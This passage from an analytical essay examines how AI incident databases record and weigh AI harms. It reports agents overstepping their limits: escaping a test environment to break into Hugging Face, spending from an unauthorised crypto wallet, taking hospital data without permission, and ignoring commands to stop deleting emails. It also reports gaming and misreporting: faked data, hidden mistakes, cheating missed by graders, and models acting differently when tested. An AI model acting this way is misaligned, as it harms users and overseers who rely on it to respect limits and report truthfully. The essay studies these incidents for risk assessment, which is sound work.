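1. It collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word associated with scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.
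2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read these posts and their images and scored each one from 0 to 9.
4. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals the developer or user did not intend. The 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a broader category that includes misaligned behaviour without concealment, so an agent that openly ignores a command to stop would count. The researchers found many cases of deception but say it is difficult to establish scheming conclusively in any single incident.

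The threshold of 5 is based on the strength of the evidence, not the amount of harm. A post with this score shows behaviour that looks more like misalignment or concealment than an ordinary error, but the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left only 182. None scored 9, and one scored 8. In that incident, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

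Two experts rated 52 posts to check the scores. Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus slightly better than they agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, on the same kind of kappa score as in MIT's pilot). This is a good result, but 52 posts are too few to detect rare mistakes, which matter when almost all posts are irrelevant. If the model had wrongly passed one irrelevant post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 posts would have been false alarms.

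The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter increased only 1.7-fold, so a general increase in such posts does not explain the result. Wider use of agents might explain it, even if the agents behaved no worse than before. Several new models and OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents, came out during these five months. The researchers had no count of all the interactions in which a model could have schemed, so they could not tell how much of the increase came from wider use and how much from worse behavior.

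The posts are also a selected sample. People on X are more likely than most to work in technology, and they post what they find dramatic. Less technical users may not recognise an incident as unusual. The researchers conclude that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher. Some of the posts could still be fake or exaggerated.

The think tank has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory. It recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to the Chinese technology news report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (IT之家, 2026). Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) also reported that incidents had nearly doubled in a month.

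The longer trend is less dramatic. July had about 10 incidents a day, the same rate as the last month of the original study. The Chinese report counts 1,664 incidents for 2026. If that covers January to July, the first five months averaged 240 incidents each, so June was unusually low and July only moderately high. The observatory may have changed its methods since March, but these figures do not show that the fivefold rise continued.

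### What the companies disclosed

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI publicly identified the models behind the intrusion as its own. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities when they got out of the test environment, reached Hugging Face's systems, and obtained solutions to the test.

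Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* describes two later disclosures. Anthropic revealed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and Meta then reported a similar case involving one outside service. Both companies had been running security tests. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but in another it continued its attack in four runs after recognising that the target was probably real.

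Reuters revealed in early September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, before OpenAI had disclosed the incident (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Outsiders could see the agents' posts on the site, so cases of this kind can be visible to people other than the developer.

Later that month, OpenAI introduced a formal system for disclosing misalignment and published six cases. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reports that all six came from models still in development. The agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes from the people supervising them.

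By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most occurred in May or June, but that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The newest four all occurred in June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. OpenAI rated two of the four critical.

In one of the four critical cases, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Its written reasoning contained repeated questions about whether this was ethical. In another, on 26 June, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet the testers had not given it. OpenAI found out in September.

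OpenAI's automated checks were part of the problem. In the hospital case, a second model graded the first one's work and did not consistently flag the behaviour. Forlini cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that OpenAI's training probably rewarded successful cheating. A grading program that misses the cheating gives the work a high score, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. In the most recent of the 19 cases, dated 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports.

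The 19 published cases may not be representative, because a company has reasons to publish both its most serious cases and its least embarrassing ones.

Anthropic had described some of its models' misbehaviour before July, in the technical documents that it publishes with new models. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, used these documents for its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions:

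| Where METR found the cases | Cases |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's documents on its models | 21 |
| METR's own tests | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

Anthropic has seven times as many public cases in this table as OpenAI, but this may only be because Anthropic published more detail. OpenAI has since released many more cases. METR also left out most of the more than 100 cheating solutions it found in its own tests, choosing the most interesting ones.

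### How the databases list these cases

The AIID added few cases of misbehaving agents at first. Atherton placed 11 of the 148 incident IDs from May to July 2026 in his group for agents and cybersecurity. Judging by their titles, only three of the 11 concern an agent that clearly acted against its operators' intentions. Most of the others involve people who used or tricked an AI system, such as a ransomware operator who attacked a database.

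One of the three is incident 1542, in which an OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, despite her commands to stop. This is apparently also one of the 698 incidents from X. It happened in February, but the AIID added it only between May and July, and the entry has a single report. Yue's job probably made it more newsworthy than a similar case involving an unknown programmer. *Scheming in the wild* found that only a small fraction of its incidents were in the AIID.

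The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page and the Hugging Face entry together list at least 14 more incidents after July in which an agent apparently exceeded its instructions. They include Anthropic's three cases, Meta's case and incident 1707, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during a research task. Incident 1707 may be the hospital case that OpenAI disclosed, but OpenAI did not name the government website in that case. In four others, coding agents reportedly deleted or reset users' files or databases. The database's incident IDs had reached at least 1846, so these 14 made up about 6 percent of the IDs added after July, compared with 2 percent from May to July.

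The editors grouped these events in different ways. They split Anthropic's disclosure into three incidents, one for each model involved. They recorded tests by the UK's AI Security Institute as one incident, although agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Another entry covers 53 instances in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites. These choices make the entries easier to read, but the number of entries is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave.

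The dates are also hard to interpret. All three Anthropic incidents are dated 30 July 2026, although they come from separate tests, so this is probably when the news came out. A chart of AIID entries by date would therefore show a burst of misbehaviour at the end of July, although the incidents may have happened earlier.

The AIM groups even more events into single incidents. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) covers both the wiki and the Hugging Face intrusion. It attributes the harm to "malfunction and misuse", although nothing in its summary suggests that a person directed the agents to attack. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) counts the observatory's 306 July cases as one incident. The monthly figure was slightly higher in February and March, although the title calls the increase a record.

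The AIM treats laboratory findings differently. OECD's *AI Misalignment Leads to Harmful and Violent Outputs in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models trained on unethical tasks gave harmful answers on other subjects. The AIM labelled it a hazard because nobody had been harmed, which fits the OECD's definition. The AIID's rules would also exclude such a study from its incident collection. The security tests by Anthropic and Meta qualify as incidents because the agents reached real companies.

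The available counts cover very different things:

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AIID, IDs added since May 2026 | Public cases in which an agent apparently exceeded its instructions | At least 17 |
| OpenAI, by 16 October 2026 | Cases of misalignment that it chose to publish | 19 |
| METR | Cases from tests and company documents | 44 |
| *Scheming in the wild* | Incidents that people posted on X in five months | 698 |
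| Loss of Control Observatory | Incidents recorded in July 2026 | 306 |

The AIID had few entries about AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in early 2026, and more a few months later. The number rose when companies searched their records and published some of what they found. Many of these events had stopped at detection or disclosure, two of the six filters, so the early count is not good evidence that such behavior was rare, nor the later rise that it had just begun. Agents may also have become more capable and more common, but the AIID's figures cannot show how much of the rise this explains.

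The figures for 2026 are probably incomplete. OpenAI took two months or more to find some of the June cases, so companies may not discover some cases from the second half of the year until 2027. A company that searches carefully will also appear to have worse models than one that does not search.

### How serious are these cases?

Even if all of these reports are accurate, a sceptic could argue that the AIID was right to contain so few of them, because its purpose is to record harm and most of the events caused little. *Scheming in the wild* found that most of the harms on X were limited, minor or easy to reverse, often because programmers had backups. METR found no case in which an agent had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

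Most of the exceptions caused data loss, financial loss or downtime rather than putting people in danger. One coding agent deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' work. Another erased a whole drive, including years of photographs. An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for far less, and an agent at Amazon's cloud business caused a 13-hour outage. The most serious case was a lawsuit that linked a chatbot to a murder-suicide. The lawsuit concerned the chatbot's support for a user's delusions, and it is unclear whether this was related to scheming.

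The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, takes the summer's intrusions more seriously. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places them at level 2 on its own scale for loss-of-control risks, citing a combination of deception, manipulation and unauthorised access to resources. It calls for sustained attention from policymakers. METR cautions that, despite its own reassuring result, it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

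Researchers also disagree about what counts as scheming. An agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood its instructions, and *Scheming in the wild* acknowledges that this kind of explanation could account for most of the damaging cases it found. A model's written reasoning does not settle whether it was scheming, because that reasoning does not always reflect what caused its behaviour. Critics of earlier laboratory experiments have argued that the prompts encouraged models to role-play as an evil AI.

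The cause makes no difference to the person who lost the files, but it matters more for predicting what later models will do. If agents delete files because they misunderstand instructions, better models should do so less often. But better models could get around restrictions more effectively if training has taught them to finish a task regardless of the rules. The Hugging Face and hospital cases are hard to explain as simple misunderstandings, since the models obtained things that their operators had not allowed them to have. Bengio's explanation about rewards would be enough to account for both cases, without assuming that the models had a secret long-term plan.

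### What reporting laws will make public

New laws will give regulators more information about such events, but the public will see little of it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act generally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke this behaviour and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Most of the 2026 cases would probably not qualify under either rule.

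New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and creates a state office that will issue annual reports. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, according to *Scheming in the wild*. The EU Act focuses on serious outcomes such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, so an intrusion with minor effects may not have to be reported.

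From 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual summary containing only anonymous, combined information. An AIID editor might learn from it how many incidents companies had reported, but probably couldn't add any of them to the database because each entry requires a specific event and an identifiable AI system.

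## Does a record of everyday harms mean that rarer dangers matter less?

Misuse, system failures, discrimination and toxicity, and misinformation together account for 88 percent of the AIID's incidents. Very few involve operators losing control of an AI system, and most of those did little damage. This record alone does not mean that governments and companies should spend their money on preventing scams, faulty software and biased decisions, and worry about loss of control only once it starts to hurt people.

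There are good reasons to take this argument seriously. The victims of scams and wrongful arrests exist now. When banks introduce a new check against scams, researchers can count scams before and after to see whether it works. Nobody can test a defence against an unprecedented disaster this way. Work on everyday harms and work on rarer dangers also compete for the same money and staff.

### Two views of speculative risks

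In the Knight First Amendment Institute's well-known essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for putting ordinary harms first. They expect AI to spread slowly and remain under human control, as earlier technologies did. Of the risks they discuss, they consider catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative". This is the risk that an advanced AI system acts against people's intentions and causes a disaster.

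They call a risk "speculative" when nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements later resolved the uncertainty. They consider nuclear war different because the risk depends on how the future unfolds, and more observation is unlikely to settle it.

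Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a dangerously misaligned system would ever get enough power to cause a catastrophe. They give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

The agent incidents of 2026 support only part of this. Much of the misbehaviour was found during testing, but OpenAI took two months or more to notice some of it. A model could also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish between tests and real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers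 can detect it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems. One of the main disputes is whether those methods will improve as fast as the models.

Narayanan and Kapoor value the AIID but do not base their case on incident counts, and they warn that its entries pass through the "selective and biased process" by which events become news. The risks they worry about most include inequality, job losses in particular occupations, concentration of power and the decline of the free press. If AI develops as they expect, these are "far more important than the catastrophic ones". But the AIID's domain for socioeconomic and environmental harms has only 24 incidents, so anyone who set priorities by AIID totals would neglect these risks almost as much as loss of control.

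*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a direct reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself within 2 to 10 years. It first objects that nuclear war is not so different from an AI catastrophe, because forecasters disagree about its likelihood too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. Two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in one. If governments can plan for nuclear war despite such disagreement, uncertainty alone is no reason to ignore the risk from AI.

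The second objection is that people should prepare for some dangers before they have proof. In its reply, the AI Futures Project cites an article from 3 March 2020 in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two views of the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought that very bad scenarios seldom happen, and did not expect this one to. The project argues that setting speculative risks aside amounts to telling very uncertain people to "act as if you're certain that it's safe".

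COVID-19 is a convenient example because that warning came true. The reply mentions another that did not, the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. Pandemics had also happened before, whereas no AI system has taken control from humanity. But the reasoning holds without the example, because it is a mistake to treat a risk as zero when it might not be.

It is less clear that Narayanan and Kapoor make this mistake. They support several precautions that would help even if their view of AI is wrong. But they reject using estimates of catastrophe to justify restrictions on who may build or own powerful AI, because they think such estimates "lack meaningful epistemic foundations".

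### Counts do not measure severity

An incident total gives a wrongly refused refund the same weight as a fatal crash. The MIT tracker tries to correct this by rating each incident in 13 categories of harm, at five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a closely related scale for a survey of experts. These are three of its ten categories:

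| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
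| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

On this scale, the father's $13,000 loss to a cloned voice counts as minor, and the $25 million fraud against Arup counts as substantial. Each step up the middle of the financial scale multiplies the loss by about 100, so one severe case can outweigh thousands of minor ones. The levels are only a ranking, so averaging them would hide these differences.

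Comparing categories is even harder. Saeri and colleagues put permanent authoritarian rule on the same row of their severity scale as 1 million deaths, but acknowledge that it might be closer to 100 million. They also left a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion when they raised the threshold for a catastrophic loss after a pilot test without changing the level below it.

The tracker's ratings need similar care. In the June 2026 export, ten incidents had the highest rating for direct financial harm. If the thresholds in the table applied, those incidents would have cost at least $1 trillion in total. The ratings were probably based on lower thresholds or inflated estimates of some losses, so the number of incidents rated "catastrophic" probably overstates the number of actual catastrophes.

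The tracker also rates one incident at a time. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that this misses harms that build up over many events, such as workers losing their jobs to AI. Many small losses can therefore add up to a large harm even though each is rated "negligible".

Severity ratings do not simply rank rare dangers above everyday ones. An older MIT AI Risk Repository page, *High Severity Multiple Categories*, reports that incidents with moderate or high ratings in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Misuse made up a growing share of these incidents, so its rise in the AIID did not consist only of trivial cases.

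### What "concentration" means

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* used the tracker's ratings to look for harms that deserve attention. It found that environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms were the most "concentrated". This does not mean that they were the worst harms or that a few victims bore most of the damage.

Concentration here describes how unevenly the incidents are spread over the five severity levels. It is high if most incidents have the same level, whichever level that is. For each type of harm, the paper makes a table with five rows, one for each level, and three columns, for direct, indirect and inferred harm. One of its two main indices is:

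R = 1/(2 × 3 × 5²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ √( Σₛ ((aᵢₛ − aⱼₛ)/āₛ)² )

Here aᵢₛ is the number of incidents at level i in column s, and āₛ is the column's average. The formula compares every level with every other level and adds up the differences. If all incidents are at one level in all three columns, that level differs from each empty level by 5 in every column, for a combined difference of √75, or about 8.66. There are eight such comparisons, counting both directions, so R is 8 × 8.66 ÷ 150, or 0.46.

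| Type of harm | How the incidents are spread | R |
|---|---|---|
| Invented type A | All negligible | 0.46 |
| Invented type B | All catastrophic | 0.46 |
| Invented type C | One-fifth at each level | 0 |
| Environmental harm in the tracker | Almost all at one level | 0.46 |
| Malicious content in the tracker | More spread out | 0.36 |

Nearly all ratings for environmental harm are "negligible". An older page, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Severity*, found only one incident whose direct environmental damage was rated above negligible.

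The paper scores ten types of harm by how far their direct ratings lean towards "severe". Malicious content scores highest and environmental harm lowest. The paper's second concentration index ranks all ten types in exactly the reverse order, so a policymaker who funded the five most concentrated types would be choosing the five whose ratings lean least towards "severe".

The paper suggests that the most concentrated types may deserve closer examination, but warns that high concentration does not by itself mean greater severity, frequency or importance. The warning should carry more weight. Physical harm is still worth examining, because a type with mostly negligible ratings can include a few terrible events that the concentration index does not single out. Incident 3, which harmed the passengers and crew of an aircraft in 2018, has a direct physical rating of 4.

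The choice of database also affects which harms rank highest. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) applied an earlier measure to the AIAAIC repository and concluded that political and physical harms needed the most urgent attention. On the MIT tracker's direct ratings, the same measure ranks democracy-related and physical harms sixth and seventh out of ten. These results don't contradict each other, because the two collections have different incidents, categories and annotation methods, but neither ranking is reliable enough to base a budget on.

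### Weighing frequency against size

Even perfect severity ratings would cover only events that have already happened. To compare common harms with rare ones, a planner has to multiply the size of each loss by how often it is likely to occur. In this invented example, AI scams are common and cheap, while a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year:

| | Scams | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
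| Expected number a year | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Loss from each | $5,000 | $100 billion |
| Expected loss a year | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Most likely total after ten years | About 100,000 | None |

After ten years, a complete database would contain about 100,000 scams and, with 90 percent probability, no disasters. But the expected yearly loss from the disaster would be 20 times that from the scams.

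This result depends on the 1 percent estimate. If the chance were 0.05 percent, the two expected losses would be equal, and at 0.01 percent the expected loss from scams would be five times that from the disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such calculations because forecasters' estimates of AI risk often vary by orders of magnitude, and there is no set of similar past events to check them against. The example supports their objection, because a hundredfold change in one guess reverses the ranking. But ignoring the disaster also involves a guess, that its probability is close to zero.

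Money is sometimes better spent on the danger with the smaller expected loss. Suppose $10 million would either halve the number of scams or reduce the chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.99 percent. The first option would save $25 million a year and the second $10 million. If a different project could reduce the chance of disaster to 0.9 percent at the same cost, it would save $100 million. Planners therefore need to know how much each measure would reduce losses, which incident counts and severity ratings don't show.

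### What six years without a catastrophe can show

The AIID has existed for six years, and no AI-related event in that time has killed a million people. Such an event would be almost impossible to miss, unlike a biased credit decision, so the gaps in news coverage hardly matter here. But six years is a short time in which to observe a rare event.

Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, p, and that each year is independent of the others. The probability of six years without one is (1 − p)⁶. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

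p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

By this standard, the record is therefore compatible with a yearly chance of up to 39 percent. Starting the count in 2012, near the start of the current deep learning era, gives 14 years and lowers the bound to 19 percent.

| Years without a catastrophe | Upper bound on the yearly chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 300 | 1% |

The 39 percent is only the yearly risk above which six quiet years would be unlikely, not an estimate of the actual risk. The record is evidence against extreme claims, since a yearly chance of 50 percent would have produced six quiet years less than 2 percent of the time. But it is almost no evidence against smaller risks. Someone who in 2020 thought a 1 percent yearly chance and no chance were equally likely should now put the probability of the 1 percent figure at about 48 percent, down from 50.

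Even these bounds are too reassuring about the future if the risk is rising. The chatbots of 2020 could not break into another company's servers, so the absence of a catastrophe then is little evidence about agents that can. If only 2026 resembles the years ahead, we have only one relevant year of data, and the upper bound is 95 percent. Better safeguards could also make the coming years safer, but the absence of earlier catastrophes would not show that either.

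An empty record would be expected whether a danger is real but rare or imaginary, so it is not evidence that the danger exists. People who want society to spend heavily on preventing loss of control therefore need other evidence, such as tests of what models can do, cases in which agents evaded restrictions, or a convincing account of how control could fail.

### How quickly the mix can change

The AIID's categories reflect what AI systems could do and how people used them at the time of the incidents. If a government had divided its safety budget in 2021 according to the incidents then on file, it would have concentrated on systems such as self-driving cars and facial recognition. It would have had little reason to prepare for cheap fake video, which overtook both in number of incidents within a few years.

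AI agents could change the mix of harms again. METR reported in November 2026 that public models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Agents that can handle longer tasks are more useful, but they also have more time to do damage before anyone checks their work.

Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, harm may occur first. In 2025, several AI developers acted without waiting for a recorded incident. They released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

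The same report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to pose such a risk. That conclusion was based on evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't account for the models that broke into outside companies' systems in 2026. Those cases do not appear to meet the report's definition, since the companies seem to have been able to stop the agents once they noticed. But they show that a judgement about "current systems" can need revision within months.

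Rapid change does not show what will come next. Fake videos became a common tool for criminals, but this does not make every other predicted danger more likely. Some recorded harms may also fade, as invented court citations apparently began to do in 2026. Planners should therefore keep some money and staff in reserve rather than commit everything to the categories that are largest today.

### What 272 experts put first

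Saeri and colleagues offer the most direct comparison with the AIID, because they asked experts about the same 24 risk subdomains that MIT uses to classify incidents. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. The paper's many co-authors include Sean McGregor, who helped develop the AIID's rules, and Simon Mylius, who designed the MIT tracker's classifier.

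For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels, according to how bad they expected the harm to be by 2030. They did this once on the assumption that nobody would introduce further AI-specific safeguards, and once on the assumption that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective measures. These were the five most severe risks without further safeguards:

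| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Share of AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | Under 1% |
| Competitive dynamics, or an AI race | 16.6% | At most 1.6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | About 0.6% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | At most 1.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | About 11% |

The AIID shares come from different versions of the data, and the two figures of 1.6 percent cover the entire socioeconomic and environmental domain. Even so, four of the five risks that experts rated most severe are almost absent from the AIID, and only false information is common there.

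The experts placed AI that pursues its own goals, the risk closest to loss of control, outside the top five. They gave it about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which they expected to fall to 9 percent if society took practical measures. Even with such measures, they put five risks above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. The last three are slow, widespread harms, and Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise two of them.

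The study's definition of catastrophe also includes harm that builds up over time. Experts judged how much harm a risk would do over five years, and one of them estimated the yearly cost of biased decisions across the whole economy. On that reading, a million AI scams a year costing $20,000 each would reach the $100 billion threshold by 2030. Everyday harms can therefore add up to a catastrophe, but the MIT tracker would not show it because it rates each incident separately.

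The experts' estimates are consistent with the absence of past catastrophes. The highest, 21.5 percent over five years, is equivalent to about 4.7 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of six years without a catastrophe is about 75 percent.

But the estimates are opinions, and they may be too high. People who specialise in AI risks and volunteer for a survey about them may worry more than other experts. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a good track record do. The study describes its results as broadly consistent with those of forecasting sites "within an order of magnitude", which could still mean that a 20 percent estimate should be close to 2 percent.

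The format may also have raised the numbers. Even with practical measures in place, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5 percent for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content. People who divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in the last box just to express uncertainty. The study did not test for this, but it would help explain why no risk had an average close to zero.

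The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The 10 percent figure is what a group of specialists believed in late 2025. The argument would be strong if the figure came from a long record of failures, but this estimate is a good reason to investigate a risk and a weak basis for ranking one risk above another. The average severity scores of the top five risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

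The experts also disagreed about what worried them most. Each could choose three risks from the full list, and only 27 percent chose the most common answer, cyberattacks and weapons. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been considering factors the severity scale does not fully capture.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers a different mix of risks, partly because Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to those at the frontier of AI's abilities. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, to complement other assessments, not because they judged biased decisions to matter less. The report includes both scams and loss of control. It describes the evidence for harm from AI-generated media as robust, but relies on laboratory studies,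 modelling and theory for some other risks. Whether it includes a risk therefore does not depend on how many victims the news has already reported.

### Where the two kinds of work overlap

Some everyday failures are warnings of worse ones. When an agent keeps deleting emails after its user tells it to stop, or an automated grader misses cheating, the same weakness could matter much more in a system with greater powers. Investigators can ask how far the agent got, what stopped it and whether the same barrier would stop a more capable model.

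Most AIID entries can't provide early warning of loss of control. Readers can learn a lot about fraud from a fake advertisement with a Slovenian surgeon's face, but almost nothing about whether operators can shut down an agent. Even a thousand more scam reports would not make the database better at this, but a few detailed reports on agents that evaded restrictions might.

The same defences can work against different kinds of AI incidents. A hospital that keeps secure backups and practises restoring them can recover faster whether a criminal or a malfunctioning AI agent wiped its files. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that stronger cybersecurity and better-protected infrastructure would help against both misuse and misaligned AI. They also support early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful events and protection for whistleblowers, regardless of how AI develops. Bengio and colleagues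 also describe incident reporting and stronger infrastructure as ways of managing AI risks, though they make no policy recommendations.

The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and control are valuable while AI systems are roughly as capable as people, because they give people more time to find better solutions. It doubts they would work against a far more capable system. In its analogy, a strong password protects people from ordinary hackers but not from a determined intelligence service. If the project is right, better everyday security is worth having but cannot replace research into giving AI systems the right goals.

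Some choices reduce one danger but make another worse. Releasing powerful models openly gives more people the means to defend themselves and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology, but a model released this way cannot be recalled if it proves dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor favour cautious steps towards wider access for now, but say that policymakers should be ready to change course if AI develops differently than the two researchers expect.
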